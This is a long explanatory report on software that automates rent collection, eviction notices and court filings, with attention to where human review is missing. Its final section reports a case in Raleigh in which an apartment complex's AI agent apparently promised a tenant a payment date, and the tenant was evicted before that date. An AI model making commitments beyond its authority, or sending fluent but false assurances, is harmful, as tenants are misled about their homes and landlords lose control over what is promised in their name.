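# When software that manages tenants and customers should defer to human judgement

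## How automated billing and enforcement work, and where discretion enters

Most landlords, energy suppliers, lenders and public agencies that collect regular payments from large numbers of people use software to do it. The software keeps an account for each person, sends reminders, adds charges and, if the person still does not pay, prepares an enforcement step, meaning an action that takes something from a person who owes money, such as an eviction filing, a lockout, a disconnection or a payment cancellation. These steps are common. American landlords filed about 2.7 million eviction cases in a typical year before the pandemic, against 5 to 6 per cent of renter households, according to *Regulating evictions*, a 2024 brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University.

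Arrears, or overdue debts, look the same on a ledger whatever caused them. One tenant may be in hospital, and another may have paid in full, but the landlord's office credited the wrong apartment. Hardship covers circumstances such as illness, job loss or bereavement that stop a person paying or make an enforcement step unusually harmful. Discretion is the power to depart from the usual step because of a person's circumstances. When people did this work by hand, much of their discretion was informal. Whoever had to write a letter or decide to go to court could put it off.

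### One missed rent payment

Suppose a tenant in the United States owes $900 on the first of the month and does not pay. The law differs from state to state, but the main stages are similar.

The process starts in the ledger, where accounting software posts the charge, finds no matching payment and marks the account overdue, with nobody involved. A bookkeeper who remembered taking the tenant's cheque could once have fixed the entry on the spot. An error is still easy to correct at this stage if someone notices it, but every later stage relies on the same balance, so an uncorrected error affects them all.

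When rent is late, the software sends a reminder by text or email. The reminder does no lasting harm, and payment ends the matter. But it replaces a phone call or visit in which a manager might have learned why the rent was late and agreed to wait. *Automated landlord* (Fields, 2022) found that online portals and apps were partly replacing such calls and visits at large investors that rent out single-family houses. One company had no management office in seven of the states where it owned houses. Fields still thought full automation of the landlord unlikely, partly because some tenants insist on paying by cheque or speaking to a person.

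DoorLoop, which sells property management software, advertises a setting that adds late fees automatically after a grace period the landlord chooses, such as five days. A landlord collecting by hand often would not charge the fee. BiggerPockets, a website for property investors, recommends software for this reason, because texting a tenant about another $30 feels personal and so it "feels easier to let it go". That reluctance was in effect a crude hardship policy. A manager using the software can still cancel a fee with a single entry, but the tenant now has to ask.

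Next the landlord serves a written notice to pay or leave. Tenants in most states get three to five days, according to Nolo's legal guide *How Evictions Work*. *The Eviction Process*, from the Berkeley Rent Board, a city regulator in California, describes the usual notice as an opportunity to "cure" the breach and avoid a lawsuit, so tenants who find the money in time can reverse this step too. Someone in the landlord's office used to decide whose notice to type. Software can now produce hundreds of notices at once and draft the lawsuit too, Capps reported for the news site CityLab in 2020.

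Enforcement becomes hard to reverse once a landlord files in court. Software can fill in the forms, but landlords have decided whether to file, and they have mostly waited. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) compares eviction filings with rent ledgers from landlords in low-income neighbourhoods, many of them in Chicago and Detroit. Half the tenants fell behind at some point. Landlords typically waited for two or three months of default before filing, and 39 per cent of tenants who fell one month behind later repaid everything. Software that filed automatically after one missed month would take all of those tenants to court. But Humphries and colleagues estimate, from a model of landlords' decisions, that most of the tenants whom landlords evicted would have paid little afterwards, and that only 15 per cent would have paid at least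 ten of the next twelve months' rent.

Landlords wait partly because an eviction costs them two to three months' rent, including legal costs, expected damage and hassle. In the same model, a $250 tax on filings cuts evictions by only 5 per cent, but it disproportionately prevents evictions of tenants who are likely to recover. If the effect also works in reverse, software that makes filing cheaper would add few evictions overall, but they would fall disproportionately on tenants who are likely to catch up.

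Texas Housers' *When eviction becomes business as usual* (2026) puts the court fee for an eviction filing at $139 in Harris County and $171 in Bexar County, low enough for landlords to rely on filing to collect rent. *Serial Eviction Filing*, a study of managers who file repeatedly against the same household, estimates that each filing costs a typical renter about $180 in fines and fees. A tenant who then pays may keep the home but still have the filing on their record. MIT's *Landlord Tech Watch* describes an experiment in which landlords reading simulated screening reports confused eviction filings with completed evictions.

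Only the court can order the tenant out, and a judge can also dismiss the case or guide the two sides to a settlement. According to the Alaska Court System, the landlord must prove at the hearing that the legal requirements are met, and a tenant who attends can present defences. In Boulder, Colorado, a landlord must drop the case if the tenant pays all the rent before judgment, but a tenant who misses the hearing faces an order to leave within 48 hours, according to the city. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the other side did not respond or appear. The judge has heard only one side, and undoing the ruling generally requires another application to the court.

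A sheriff or another officer carries out the lockout, changing the locks and removing the tenant's belongings. Software can prepare the request for the lockout, but the landlord can still decide not to go ahead. In the ledgers that Humphries and colleagues studied, tenants moved out on average four to five months after the filing. Once the landlord has let the home to someone else, the tenant is unlikely to get it back. Courts in New York City and Chicago assign eviction cases to judges at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Researchers whose work SIEPR summarises used this to isolate the effect of losing a case. They found that an eviction judgment lowered tenants' incomes and access to credit, and increased their use of homeless shelters and emergency rooms.

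Energy billing follows a similar sequence, from meter reading to bill, reminder, warning notice and finally disconnection or, in Britain, a switch to a prepayment meter that cuts the supply when the credit runs out. With a smart meter, the supplier can take the last step remotely, so no engineer visits who might see medical equipment and decide not to go ahead. The supplier can restore power quickly, but this does not undo any harm the household suffered while it was off.

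### Rules, scores and language models

Much of this chain runs on fixed rules, such as adding $30 to any balance still unpaid on day six. A fixed rule treats every account alike, and anyone who can read it can predict what it will do. But it can't account for facts the database has no field for. If the rule is wrong, it affects everyone it covers and can produce thousands of errors before anyone complains.

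A predictive score uses past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a debtor paying. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, describe how the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines analyses its data to separate promising claims from hopeless ones before it spends money on debt collectors. A score that is right on average can still be wrong about a particular person, and a single case seldom shows whether it was. Mistakes are even harder to find after an eviction, because the tenant can no longer make the payments that would have shown the score was wrong.

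Language-model assistants write and answer messages in ordinary language. A tenant can explain at midnight that wages are late and ask for a payment plan, which no fixed rule or score allows for. The danger is that the assistant sends a fluent but false message, such as one confirming a plan that is never recorded in the ledger. It may also miss why a remark about a hospital appointment matters. Its wording varies between conversations, so ten good transcripts are weak evidence that the eleventh will be good. Companies can combine scores, rules and assistants in one product. If a score selects the tenants, a rule sets the date and an assistant writes the text, a complaint about the text may lead back to an error in the score.

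### From the front desk to the design office

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the standard account of discretion among junior officials. Police officers, teachers, welfare workers and judges deal directly with the public, with wide latitude and some independence from their superiors. Legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but a police officer chooses whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Lipsky argued that such decisions, together with the routines workers invent to get through too many cases, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". The poorer people are, the more influence these officials tend to have over them. Lipsky recognised that officials under pressure could fall into favouritism and stereotyping, but still rejected handing decisions about people over to machines.

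Lipsky's account of public employees fits rental housing well enough. For *Working With Them*, Balzarini and Boyd (2021) interviewed 71 landlords and property managers in Philadelphia. Small landlords often found eviction more burdensome than the alternatives, so they agreed to payment plans, adjusted rents or accepted services in place of rent. What happened to a tenant in arrears depended more on these habits than on the terms of the lease. Larger owners mostly follow standard processes and are far more likely to bring eviction cases, according to *How Landlords of Small Rental Properties Decide Who Gets Housed* in Urban Affairs Review.

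Software moves discretion away from the officials who handle individual cases. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch public services, including student grants. Grant officials once judged each applicant individually, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave women less than men because women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. The agency introduced computers in the mid-1960s, and automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. Under a new law in 1986, the computer made decisions without them, and a person reviewed a case only if the student lodged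 a formal objection.

Traffic fines changed faster. Before 1990 a prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if there was convincing evidence that a road sign had been missing. The system introduced that year let cameras and computers issue a fixed penalty with no human involvement, and neither the law nor the collection agency made allowance for a missing sign. At first the penalty notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

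Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these services passed to the system designers, legal staff and programmers who choose how to define a vague term and which exceptions to provide for, and who need never meet the people affected. A landlord's five-day grace period is the same sort of choice, made once for every tenant. Automation brought gains, because software "will not look out the window" to see who came by car. But rigid rules can also be arbitrary when they exclude the facts of a case, and Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses and a guarantee that staff would assess a person's situation on request. *Digital Discretion*, a later review of the research, concluded that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services while weakening professional and relational ones.

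### A person who can change the outcome

The student grants also show why putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough. In the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". This process had a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before an automated decision takes effect, whether or not that person examines the case. Human review means that a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome examines the case. An official who opened the file, saw that a parent had just lost a job and could raise the grant would have been reviewing it. The two look much alike from outside, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce human review to pressing a button.

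A reviewer can judge only the cases they receive. Referral, also called escalation or hand-off, means sending a case from software to a person for decision, and the system's designers largely determine when it happens. In the Netherlands, Zouridis and colleagues report, computers decided 77 per cent of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Staff handled the rest, chiefly cases that the software had flagged as a fraud risk or that had foreign elements and missing data. Hardship was not among these triggers. The agencies relied on citizens to report errors, and their systems sometimes could not delete a decision that an official had withdrawn, only add a note that it was inaccurate.

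Putting a person at every stage would be slow and expensive, and the Dutch officials' views on sewing show that personal judgement can be unfair. A reminder hardly needs a person's review, but a court filing or a disconnection can do harm that a later correction can't repair. Which enforcement steps should wait for a person, and what must that person be able to do?

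## Software that generates eviction notices and court filings

Several companies sell software that landlords use to turn a record of missed rent into a court filing. ClickNotices, an early example, began in 2010 by processing the paperwork for rent cases in Maryland. Capps reported that by early 2020 it operated in 13 states and connected to the accounting programs that big landlords use. According to GlobeSt's *ClickNotices Expands MF Delinquency Service to PA* (2015), the company also filed the court forms, paid the fees, served the tenants, attended the hearings and coordinated with sheriffs.

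### From a balance to a lawsuit

These products start with a balance from the landlord's accounts. EvictSync, a product launching in 2026, copies balances every morning from AppFolio, a property management program. With Easy Eviction's *Property Management Portal*, the landlord exports a list of tenants from its own software, uploads it, matches up the columns and creates a batch of eviction cases.

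The landlord also sets a threshold, such as a balance of $500, above which EvictSync acts. If the tenant with $900 of unpaid rent appears in the morning's data, the software fills in a template with the tenant's details, the sum and the deadline, sends the notice and starts counting the days. It also assembles a filing packet for the court. EvictSync advertises this whole stage as "no human required".

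An attorney or filing agent then receives the case with the payment history, the lease terms and proof that the notice was served. Filing can be quick. MRI Software, whose property management program connects to ClickNotices, says managers can file and track late-rent notices, lawsuits and evictions from a single web interface.

How much of this work a person reviews depends on the software's settings. EvictSync gives each tenant a risk score. A tenant who is late for the first time gets a reminder, but the company says a chronic non-payer with a score of 90 "gets auto-filed on the 20th with zero intervention". On the same page, it tells landlords that they approve the decisions that matter. Landlords can choose a different level of automation for each building, so if two tenants owe the same amount, a person may read only one of their files before it goes to court.

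### Where a person still has to act

A judge still decides the case and an officer still carries out the lockout, but the rules for earlier steps vary. EvictSync has built some of these rules into its product. In New Jersey, it requires landlords that are limited liability companies to have an attorney, and in Texas, it provides for a constable to serve the papers.

Maryland required much less when Capps wrote in 2020. A landlord there did not need a lawyer in rent court, so a filing company could send an agent. Matthew Vocci, a lawyer who represents tenants, told Capps that these agents were rarely lawyers and might appear in some courts three or four times a week. They typically brought little more than a spreadsheet of names and alleged debts. Maryland also did not require advance notice then, so a tenant might first learn of the problem when the sheriff posted a notice on the door.

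Even a human agent working from a spreadsheet can't tell a tenant who has not paid from one whose payment is missing from the ledger. Vocci said that most of these mass filings succeed by default, with no tenant there to point out a mistake.

### Senator Smith's letter

In August 2024 Senator Tina Smith of Minnesota, who chaired the Senate's housing subcommittee, wrote to the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to ask the division to look into automated eviction filings. Smith was concerned that corporate landlords were using software to file repeated and sometimes mistaken cases, and that this could violate federal civil rights law.

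Some of the letter's claims are less well supported than its footnotes suggest. Smith named five "one-click-eviction" products: Nationwide Evictions, ClickNotices, CaseAct, Connect2Court and EasyEviction. Smith cited Capps's article for the list, but Capps mentioned only ClickNotices and a competitor, eWrit Filings. Smith also wrote that many automated filings used artificial intelligence, whereas Capps described templates, bulk notices and links to accounting programs.

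The figures on landlords are better supported. Smith wrote that large landlords file evictions at two to three times the rate of smaller ones, often over less money. Both findings come from *The Social and Institutional Contexts Underlying Landlords' Eviction Practices* (Gomory, 2021), a study of Boston that used more than four million property tax records, business filings and eviction documents covering fifteen years. Gomory found that differences between tenants did not explain the gap.

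*How Ownership Structure Impacts Eviction Rates* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that large landlords, those with 15 or more properties, filed for eviction 186 per cent more often than small ones. Buildings had similar filing rates before they changed hands. When a large owner bought one, filings quadrupled in the year of the sale and then stayed higher than before. A new owner may also change the rents, so a change in filing policy may not explain the whole increase. But the similar rates before the sale are evidence against the idea that large owners simply buy buildings full of tenants who pay late.

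A filing by a large landlord also had 68 per cent lower odds of ending in eviction. Gomory argues that small landlords know their tenants and find eviction morally difficult, while large landlords deal with tenants impersonally and treat eviction as routine business. Large landlords still evicted at higher rates than small ones because they filed so often.

The $180 that Smith gives as the average cost of a filing to a tenant is an estimate from *Serial Eviction Filing*. According to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *State and Municipal Legal Barriers May Reduce Serial Eviction Filings* (2020), the researchers added each county's filing fee, which landlords often pass on to the tenant, to an assumed late fee of 10 per cent of the median local rent. At a rent of $900, for example, a total of $180 would consist of a $90 late fee and a filing fee of about $90. The researchers did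 not ask tenants what they had paid. The true cost could be lower where a landlord absorbs the fee and higher elsewhere. Smith cited reports of Minnesota renters paying over $400 in court fees.

### Filing to collect the rent

The same research also examines why landlords file at all. In *Serial Eviction Filings*, Leung, Hepburn and Desmond (2020) recall seeing landlords repeatedly sue the same tenant at the same address, and at first suspecting errors in the data. From 8.1 million court records covering 958 counties in 28 states between 2010 and 2016, they focused on 1.1 million from 2014. They removed duplicates and commercial cases, then matched the rest by name and address. Of the households that landlords took to court that year, 30.4 per cent faced more than one case at the same address, and in Delaware the share was 56.3 per cent.

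To find out why, Leung and colleagues interviewed 43 property managers, attorneys and court officials in two similar cities. In Charleston, South Carolina, where filing was quick and cheap, managers filed to get the attention of tenants who were behind on rent, knowing most could still pay. In Mobile, Alabama, where filing cost more, managers made extra calls and visits and negotiated payment plans. Tenants' circumstances were similar in both cities, but only the Mobile managers had a strong reason to ask about them.

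Some managers said that company policy left them little room to negotiate. Managers in Charleston also said they had to file against every tenant in arrears to avoid any appearance of discrimination. According to Smith, some eviction software companies similarly argue that treating all tenants identically upholds fair housing law. Identical treatment prevents managers from excusing only the tenants they like, but it doesn't ensure that the burden falls evenly. Smith pointed out that Black Americans are roughly a fifth of renters but receive more than half of eviction filings.

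*Every Month Like Clockwork* (Watson, Garboden and colleagues, 2023) examined 187,725 eviction filings in Washington, DC, from 2014 to 2019. Ninety-five per cent of them did not end with an officer removing the tenant. The study grouped filings against the same household into chains, allowing gaps of up to six months, and found that 64 per cent of filings belonged to a chain of two or more. The typical household in a chain faced a filing about every other month, and few households faced one every month.

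Households with more than 17 filings in a chain were about half as likely to lose their home through the court as households with only one filing, the opposite of what one would expect if landlords were filing to remove people. In apartment buildings, 106 landlords accounted for 90 per cent of the chains of seven or more filings. Larger landlords were more likely to file serially even after Watson and colleagues allowed for the building, the neighbourhood and, in a smaller sample, the rent. They caution that large landlords' tenants may differ in ways that don't appear in the records, so the study can't establish that size is the cause.

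Texas Housers counted 1,251 serial filings at the 30 properties with the most eviction filings in Bexar County, which includes San Antonio. These made up 37.5 per cent of those properties' filings. One tenant had 12 cases in one year, most of which the court dismissed or the landlord dropped. At an estimated $180 each, 12 filings would add $2,160 to a tenant's costs.

Some of these cases arise because rent and wages are paid on different schedules. Leung and colleagues note that only 5.4 per cent of private businesses in the United States pay their staff monthly, while most rent falls due once a month. A tenant whose wages arrive on the 5th will cross the same threshold every month and pay a few days later. Software that reacts to the balance will respond each time. A manager who knew about the payday could prevent this by moving the due date once.

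### The harm to a tenant who stays

Meeder explained in the Minnesota Law Review that, under the rules then in force, eviction records in the state became public as soon as a landlord filed. The records showed that someone had made a complaint, but not whether it had merit. Even tenants who settled and kept to the terms must file a motion to have the record expunged, meaning removed from public view, according to a presentation by HOME Line (2024), a Minnesota tenants' organisation.

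Landlords find these records through screening companies. The National Housing Law Project's *Johnson v. LRN Brief of Amici Curiae*, a 2026 court submission in support of tenants, cites evidence that landlords use the reports to reject anyone with a filing, whatever the outcome. It also cites research from New York City and the Chicago area in which tenants had more debt and less access to credit for several years after a case, whatever the outcome. The tenants' finances were often getting worse before the landlord filed, so the filing did not cause all of these problems. The evidence on the effects of eviction judgments is stronger because it comes from cases randomly assigned to judges.

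### The vendors' reply

Matt Barbieri, the chief executive of ClickNotices, told Capps that court is "the last resort in terms of collecting rent," and the company denies that its purpose is to bring more people there. Barbieri said large property managers barely communicate with tenants between the first and the sixth of the month. ClickNotices could fill that gap with automated texts and emails, a job some landlords now give to AI assistants. It also encouraged its clients to ask why the rent was late. More contact gives landlords and tenants more chances to settle before lawyers become involved. Barbieri also said the company supported additional notice requirements.

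Leung and colleagues found partial support for this when they compared six features of local law that might discourage serial filing, including the cost of filing, the time a case takes and whether the parties must hire attorneys. When each feature was considered separately, only a required period of notice to the tenant before filing was associated with significantly fewer serial filings. Early notice may well help, but a legal notice period also makes the landlord wait, which an automated email doesn't do on its own. Capps observed that when notifications fail, the same software lets the landlord go to court with a click of the mouse.

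Capps gives no figures for how many notices end in settlement, and even a high number would be hard to interpret, because tenants can agree to pay money they don't owe. The National Housing Law Project argues that tenants who dispute part of a debt risk losing the payment plan or rental assistance that would cover the rest. Many therefore pay the full amount, which gives landlords an incentive to inflate it.

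The brief concerns three Minnesota tenants who sued Landlord Resource Network, a company that filed eviction cases for their landlords. According to the National Housing Law Project, the tenants allege that the company tried to collect thousands of dollars they had already paid or did not owe. A federal district court ruled against them, and they appealed. Smith's letter describes an earlier Minnesota lawsuit against a law firm that advertised automated evictions and allegedly filed thousands of complaints without adequate checks. That firm had to change its practices, pay the affected renters and have their records expunged.

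The studies of serial filing can't be used to determine how much software contributes to it, because they relied on court and property records, which don't show who used a product like ClickNotices. Large landlords file more often and are also likely customers for such software, so the effects of size and software are hard to separate. It is reasonable to expect that easier filing will lead to more filings, since Leung and colleagues found fewer serial cases where the law put more obstacles in landlords' way. But the software doesn't remove the court fee, and large landlords were filing serially in places where the process was cheap well before the newest products appeared.

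### The FTC and Invitation Homes

Less than six weeks after Smith's letter, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Invitation Homes, the country's largest landlord of single-family houses. The FTC's investigation must have begun well before the letter. Most of the case concerned hidden fees and security deposits, but the FTC (2024) also accused the company of unfair eviction practices.

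For nearly a year from September 2020, a federal pandemic order protected tenants from eviction if they gave their landlord a declaration that they met certain criteria. The declaration worked as a stop rule, a condition that halts an enforcement step regardless of the score or balance. The FTC alleged that Invitation Homes steered tenants away from the declaration and towards the company's own "Hardship Affidavit", which gave them no legal protection.

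Tenants could complete the affidavit on the company's website, and their answers went into its main system of record, but they could submit the federal declaration only as an email attachment or on paper at an office. According to the FTC, the company had no systematic way to track the declarations before it began eviction proceedings. A rule to stop a filing fails if the person or program preparing it has no record that the rule applies. If a tenant did submit a declaration, the company's policy was to continue the case and ask the judge whether the declaration was valid.

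The FTC also alleged that Invitation Homes started eviction proceedings against tenants it knew had moved out. The company told one woman that leaving would keep an eviction off her rental history, but filed against her after she left. Some of these cases later appeared in background reports when the tenants were looking for new housing. The FTC did not blame software for the filings, but a check for a recorded move-out date would have flagged any case where the company had entered one.

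Elsewhere in the complaint, the FTC quotes an executive who told a superior that deposit refunds were so automated that staff weren't looking closely at charges before they reached a resident's ledger. The executive was talking about former tenants' deposits, not evictions, but the weakness is the same. Once a charge is in the ledger, the next program or employee treats it as a debt.

Invitation Homes agreed to pay $48 million without admitting wrongdoing, Veiga reported in *America's largest owner of single-family rental homes agrees to pay $48m* (2024). The terms the FTC announced require the company to tell tenants about programmes that help people facing eviction, and bar it from filing cases against certain tenants who have moved out and told the company. Neither term requires a person to review a case before the company files it. A court approved the agreement, according to Consumer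 Finance Monitor's *Court approves FTC agreement with Invitation Homes* (2024).

In March 2026 the FTC announced that it was sending tenants 444,131 refund cheques worth more than $47.2 million, an average of about $106. The refunds were for undisclosed fees and improper charges, not eviction filings. The case also did not settle whether automated filing can violate civil rights law, the question in Smith's letter.

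### Two notices to tenants who said they had paid

FOX8, a North Carolina television station, reported that a student in Greensboro had received a notice to pay within ten days or face an eviction filing. Her landlord's records showed her almost $3,000 behind, nearly five months of her $620 rent. Her roommate's mother, who had co-signed the lease, showed the station receipts for every month, which she had compared with bank records. The student couldn't pay the next month's rent because the landlord's payment website had locked her out.

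The management company, Varsity Campus, ran two neighbouring apartment complexes, and the student had an account at each. Its director of property operations told FOX8 that she had made several payments to the wrong one. Staff at her own complex could not see the other complex's accounts, so they could not have known about those payments. An automated service sent the notice. The company fixed the problem the day after the notice arrived, once FOX8 had taken up the complaint, and called it an isolated situation.

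A reconciliation check compares a balance with other records of the money received before the software acts on it. Here it would have searched every property the company managed for accounts in the same tenant's name. The student's account at her own complex showed about $3,000 owing. If she had no lease at the other complex, her account there would have shown a credit of about the same amount, since it had received payments but no rent was due. The software could then have held the notice and referred the case to someone with access to both ledgers. The reviewer would have needed both, because even a careful manager who saw only the account at the student's own complex could have concluded that she owed the money.

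Another tenant's complaint rests on much weaker evidence. On 2 December 2026 a tenant in Kentucky wrote on Reddit that their landlord's system threatened them with eviction every month even though they paid on time. International Business Times UK's *Tenant Claims Landlord's Automated System Threatens Eviction Every Month* reported the post, which included what appeared to be a screenshot of a seven-day notice to vacate. Nobody has independently confirmed the story or established what technology sent the notices, and the landlord's side is missing.

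By the tenant's account, the rent leaves their bank automatically on the 1st of the month. The landlord's system takes 48 hours to record the payment but sends the notice on the 2nd. The tenant had called every month since moving in, and each time employees confirm that they have the money and say that the email is AI-generated and the tenant can ignore it.

If that account is right, the ledger is wrong on the 2nd and correct by the end of the 3rd. The software could check with the payment processor for a pending payment before sending a notice. A cruder fix would be to hold all notices until the 4th, which would mean a two-day delay in notifying tenants who really hadn't paid. Copying the balance more often would not help, because each copy would come from the same out-of-date ledger. Employees knew about the error, but that did not stop the next notice. Their advice to ignore the emails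 is also risky, because a tenant who gets used to doing so may ignore a genuine one.

With automatic filing, software that rechecked the balance before filing would have dropped the Kentucky case, because the balance would have corrected itself before the seven days ran out. The Greensboro balance would have stayed wrong, and the landlord's software would have been ready to file on the eleventh day.

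Checks of this kind confirm only that the ledger has recorded payments properly, not that the landlord was entitled to charge the money. *Attorney General Ellison secures over $5 million in relief for Minnesota renters* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a lawsuit against the landlord IPG, which allegedly began charging thousands of tenants exorbitant electricity and gas fees in the middle of their leases. According to the lawsuit, IPG filed dozens of eviction cases at one apartment complex in April 2023 over fake or illegal fees. IPG dismissed the cases and had them expunged after the attorney general's office stepped in. A reconciliation check would not have stopped any of these cases, because the tenants really hadn't paid the fees.

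## AI assistants that negotiate late rent, and a disputed eviction in Raleigh

The tenants in Greensboro and Kentucky had to reach an employee to dispute a notice that software had sent. Large landlords now also use assistants built on language models, which can answer questions about a bill and agree on a payment date. One supplier is EliseAI, a New York company that began with a chatbot for prospective tenants and added rent collection in 2023. Investors valued it at $4 billion in September 2026 (Srivastava, *AI startup EliseAI valued at $4 billion in latest funding round*).

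### From the first reminder to the eviction prompt

Suppose the tenant who owes $900 rents from a landlord that uses DelinquencyAI, EliseAI's collection product. The software copies balances from the landlord's accounting program several times a day. According to EliseAI's *Getting Started with DelinquencyAI*, the software normally starts texting and emailing on the second of the month and sends up to three reminders a week until the tenant pays. It sends them only between 10 am and 6 pm. Roommates on the lease receive them too, and guarantors get the emails, so a parent who co-signed may learn of the debt from the software.

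EliseAI also sorts tenants by payment history. Those who usually pay on time may get their first reminder later, which gives their payments time to clear. A delay like this would have helped the Kentucky tenant. Jacob Kosior, an EliseAI vice-president, said in Bisnow's late-2024 article *AI Is Coming For Delinquent Renters* that the assistant becomes more pointed and direct with tenants who often pay late. One landlord named the strictest of its three bots Hunter, according to Xataka On's *Some Americans Can’t Talk to Their Landlords, Who Are Hiring AI Chatbots*.

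If the tenant replies that the money will come on the 20th, which EliseAI calls a promise to pay, the assistant's answer depends on the landlord's settings. The landlord can have the assistant automatically accept promises below a chosen amount, or pass every promise to staff. The landlord can also set a day of the month after which the assistant declines all promises. By default, this is the day on which the landlord may file for eviction. With a limit of $1,000 and a filing day of the 15th, the assistant can accept a promise of $900 made on the 10th and decline the same promise made on the 16th without anyone in the landlord's office reading either message.

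EliseAI's guide for landlords requires staff to set up payment plans by hand, after which the assistant sends the reminders. EliseAI describes the product more loosely to potential customers, saying it "can set up payment plans".

The assistant refers a case by creating a task for staff. EliseAI's *Delinquency Tasks* describes three occasions for this: the assistant needs help with a reply, the tenant asks for a phone call, or the eviction filing day arrives. Hardship alone does not create a task. A tenant who mentions an operation will reach a person only by asking for a call, or if the model decides it needs help answering the remark. Once it creates a task, the assistant stops messaging the tenant until someone completes it. The eviction timetable does not pause, so a tenant could still be waiting for an answer when the deadline on a notice passes.

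On the filing day, the software prompts staff to say whether the tenant is under eviction. If they press "yes", the assistant stops all communication with the tenant. If they press "no", it continues sending reminders until the next filing day. Kosior showed Bisnow a similar prompt about a tenant who had owed $923.47 for 15 days. The message to the manager read, "Have you initiated the eviction process?"

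A human is in the loop because a manager has to press the button, but the prompt showed the manager only the size and age of the debt. It left out the reason for the delay and anything the assistant had agreed to. It also raised eviction after 15 days, much sooner than the landlords that Humphries and colleagues studied usually went to court.

EliseAI's software drafts the formal demand for rent that comes before an eviction case. It did not file evictions when Kosior spoke to Bisnow, though Kosior expected the company to look at automating more of the process. According to EliseAI, managers in a large market may deliver more than 1,000 of these demands a month, and filling them in one at a time can put eviction filings behind schedule. With the software, staff can review, sign and print a batch within minutes. Comparing each demand with the ledger and the tenant's messages might take five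 minutes, or about 83 hours for 1,000, so a manager who signs a large batch in minutes can't be doing much review.

### What landlords report

Brookfield, a large property owner, told Bisnow that the share of rent it collected at one pilot building rose from 97.6 to 99.6 per cent, and that the building reached that level 14 days sooner on average. By these figures, unpaid rent fell by five-sixths, from 2.4 to 0.4 per cent. Brookfield then introduced the software at all of its more than 100 apartment buildings. The collection figures are the company's own and come from a single building, with no similar building for comparison.

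Results elsewhere were smaller. Cardinal Group, which ran the first trial of the collection product, saw an increase of 1.5 to 2 per cent, according to Kosior, who used to work there. *2025 Wrapped*, EliseAI's annual review (Walsh, 2025), put the average improvement at one percentage point, half of what Brookfield reported.

Walsh also wrote that EliseAI had helped landlords recover $4.14 billion from late accounts in 2025. Tenants would probably have paid much of that money anyway, since many who fall a month behind later repay everything. The one-point increase is a better guide to what the software adds, but it doesn't show whether the extra rent came from people who had forgotten to pay or from people who went without something else to pay it.

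By late 2024, landlords were using the collection product in 1,073,000 apartments. More recent figures cover EliseAI's wider business. *AI That Improves How We Live*, published by the company, puts its reach at one in six apartments, though some landlords may use its software only for leasing or repairs. Walsh counted 60 million messages to residents in 2025, about a fifth of them outside office hours. When a tenant asks a question about arrears at the weekend that needs a person, the assistant normally replies that someone will answer on the next business day.

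### Laura Mack's eviction

Laura Mack rented a home at Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh, North Carolina. The local broadcaster WRAL investigated her eviction and examined the emails at the centre of it. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the complex told residents in December 2025 that a new AI agent, Olivia, could deal with questions about rent and maintenance. Reporters have not named the company that makes Olivia, and nothing connects Olivia to EliseAI.

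Alfred Leach, a spokesman for the complex, told WRAL that a local court ruled for the landlord on 23 October 2026. Mack reported a serious ceiling leak to Olivia on 31 October, and a maintenance worker arrived within an hour, but the repair took until 12 November, according to HeadTopics' *Raleigh Tenant Evicted After AI Chatbot Granted Rent Extension*.

The emails date from Sunday 8 November, sixteen days after the judgment. In the first, Mack was asked when she could pay the full $3,934.17. She asked whether she could pay on 30 November. Sukheja's *Woman evicted from North Carolina home after apartment's AI assistant approves rent* quotes the same-day reply: "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works." The correspondence also included sympathy about the hole in her bathroom ceiling, and the sign-off was "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments".

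Jennings reports in *Raleigh Tenant Gets An Email Saying She Has Until The 30th* that Mack heard nothing more from the office for eight days. An eviction notice arrived on 16 November. When she contacted the leasing office, she says, an agent told her that Olivia had written the emails and had approved the date by mistake. Leach says staff told Mack on 18 November that a payment arrangement would not change the lockout. On 19 November Mack asked the court to intervene, and it refused the same day. Sukheja calls this a motion to appeal, while Jennings calls it a request to set the order aside. Mack lost her home that day, eleven days before the date in the email, and moved to a hotel.

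The two sides disagree about what the emails meant. Leach says they concerned a balance that Mack owed whether or not she kept the home, and that they did not address or change the court's order. Mack accepts that she owed the rent but says she planned on having until the 30th "to either get it paid or go". She also told WRAL that courts had ruled against her before and the complex had let her stay once she paid.

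It is also uncertain who or what wrote the emails. The claim that Olivia wrote them comes from Mack's account of her conversation with the leasing agent. Jennings writes that Leach neither confirmed nor denied it.

### Four places where the process could have stopped

If Olivia did write the emails, it had enough information to mention the ceiling, but its question suited a tenant who could still keep her home by paying. Either it had no access to the judgment or nobody had set it up to treat tenants with judgments differently. By default, EliseAI's product sends no unprompted messages to tenants under eviction, although a landlord can ask the company to change that. A similar rule at Colony would have stopped the first email if the software had a record of the judgment.

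That safeguard relies on the landlord's records. In EliseAI's system, staff confirm on the filing day whether a tenant is under eviction, and if they press "no" by mistake, the reminders continue. A direct link to the court's records would depend less on staff input. The assistant should also stop answering questions about payment once there is a judgment, and refer the tenant to whoever is handling the case. Otherwise a tenant who writes first could still receive the same promise.

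Olivia also appears to have had no effective limit on the dates it could accept. EliseAI's settings would have let a landlord send every promise to staff, and an employee who knew about the judgment could have refused the extension or arranged to postpone the lockout. A fixed cut-off date would have spared Mack the false hope by triggering an automatic refusal, but no one would have considered whether she should have more time.

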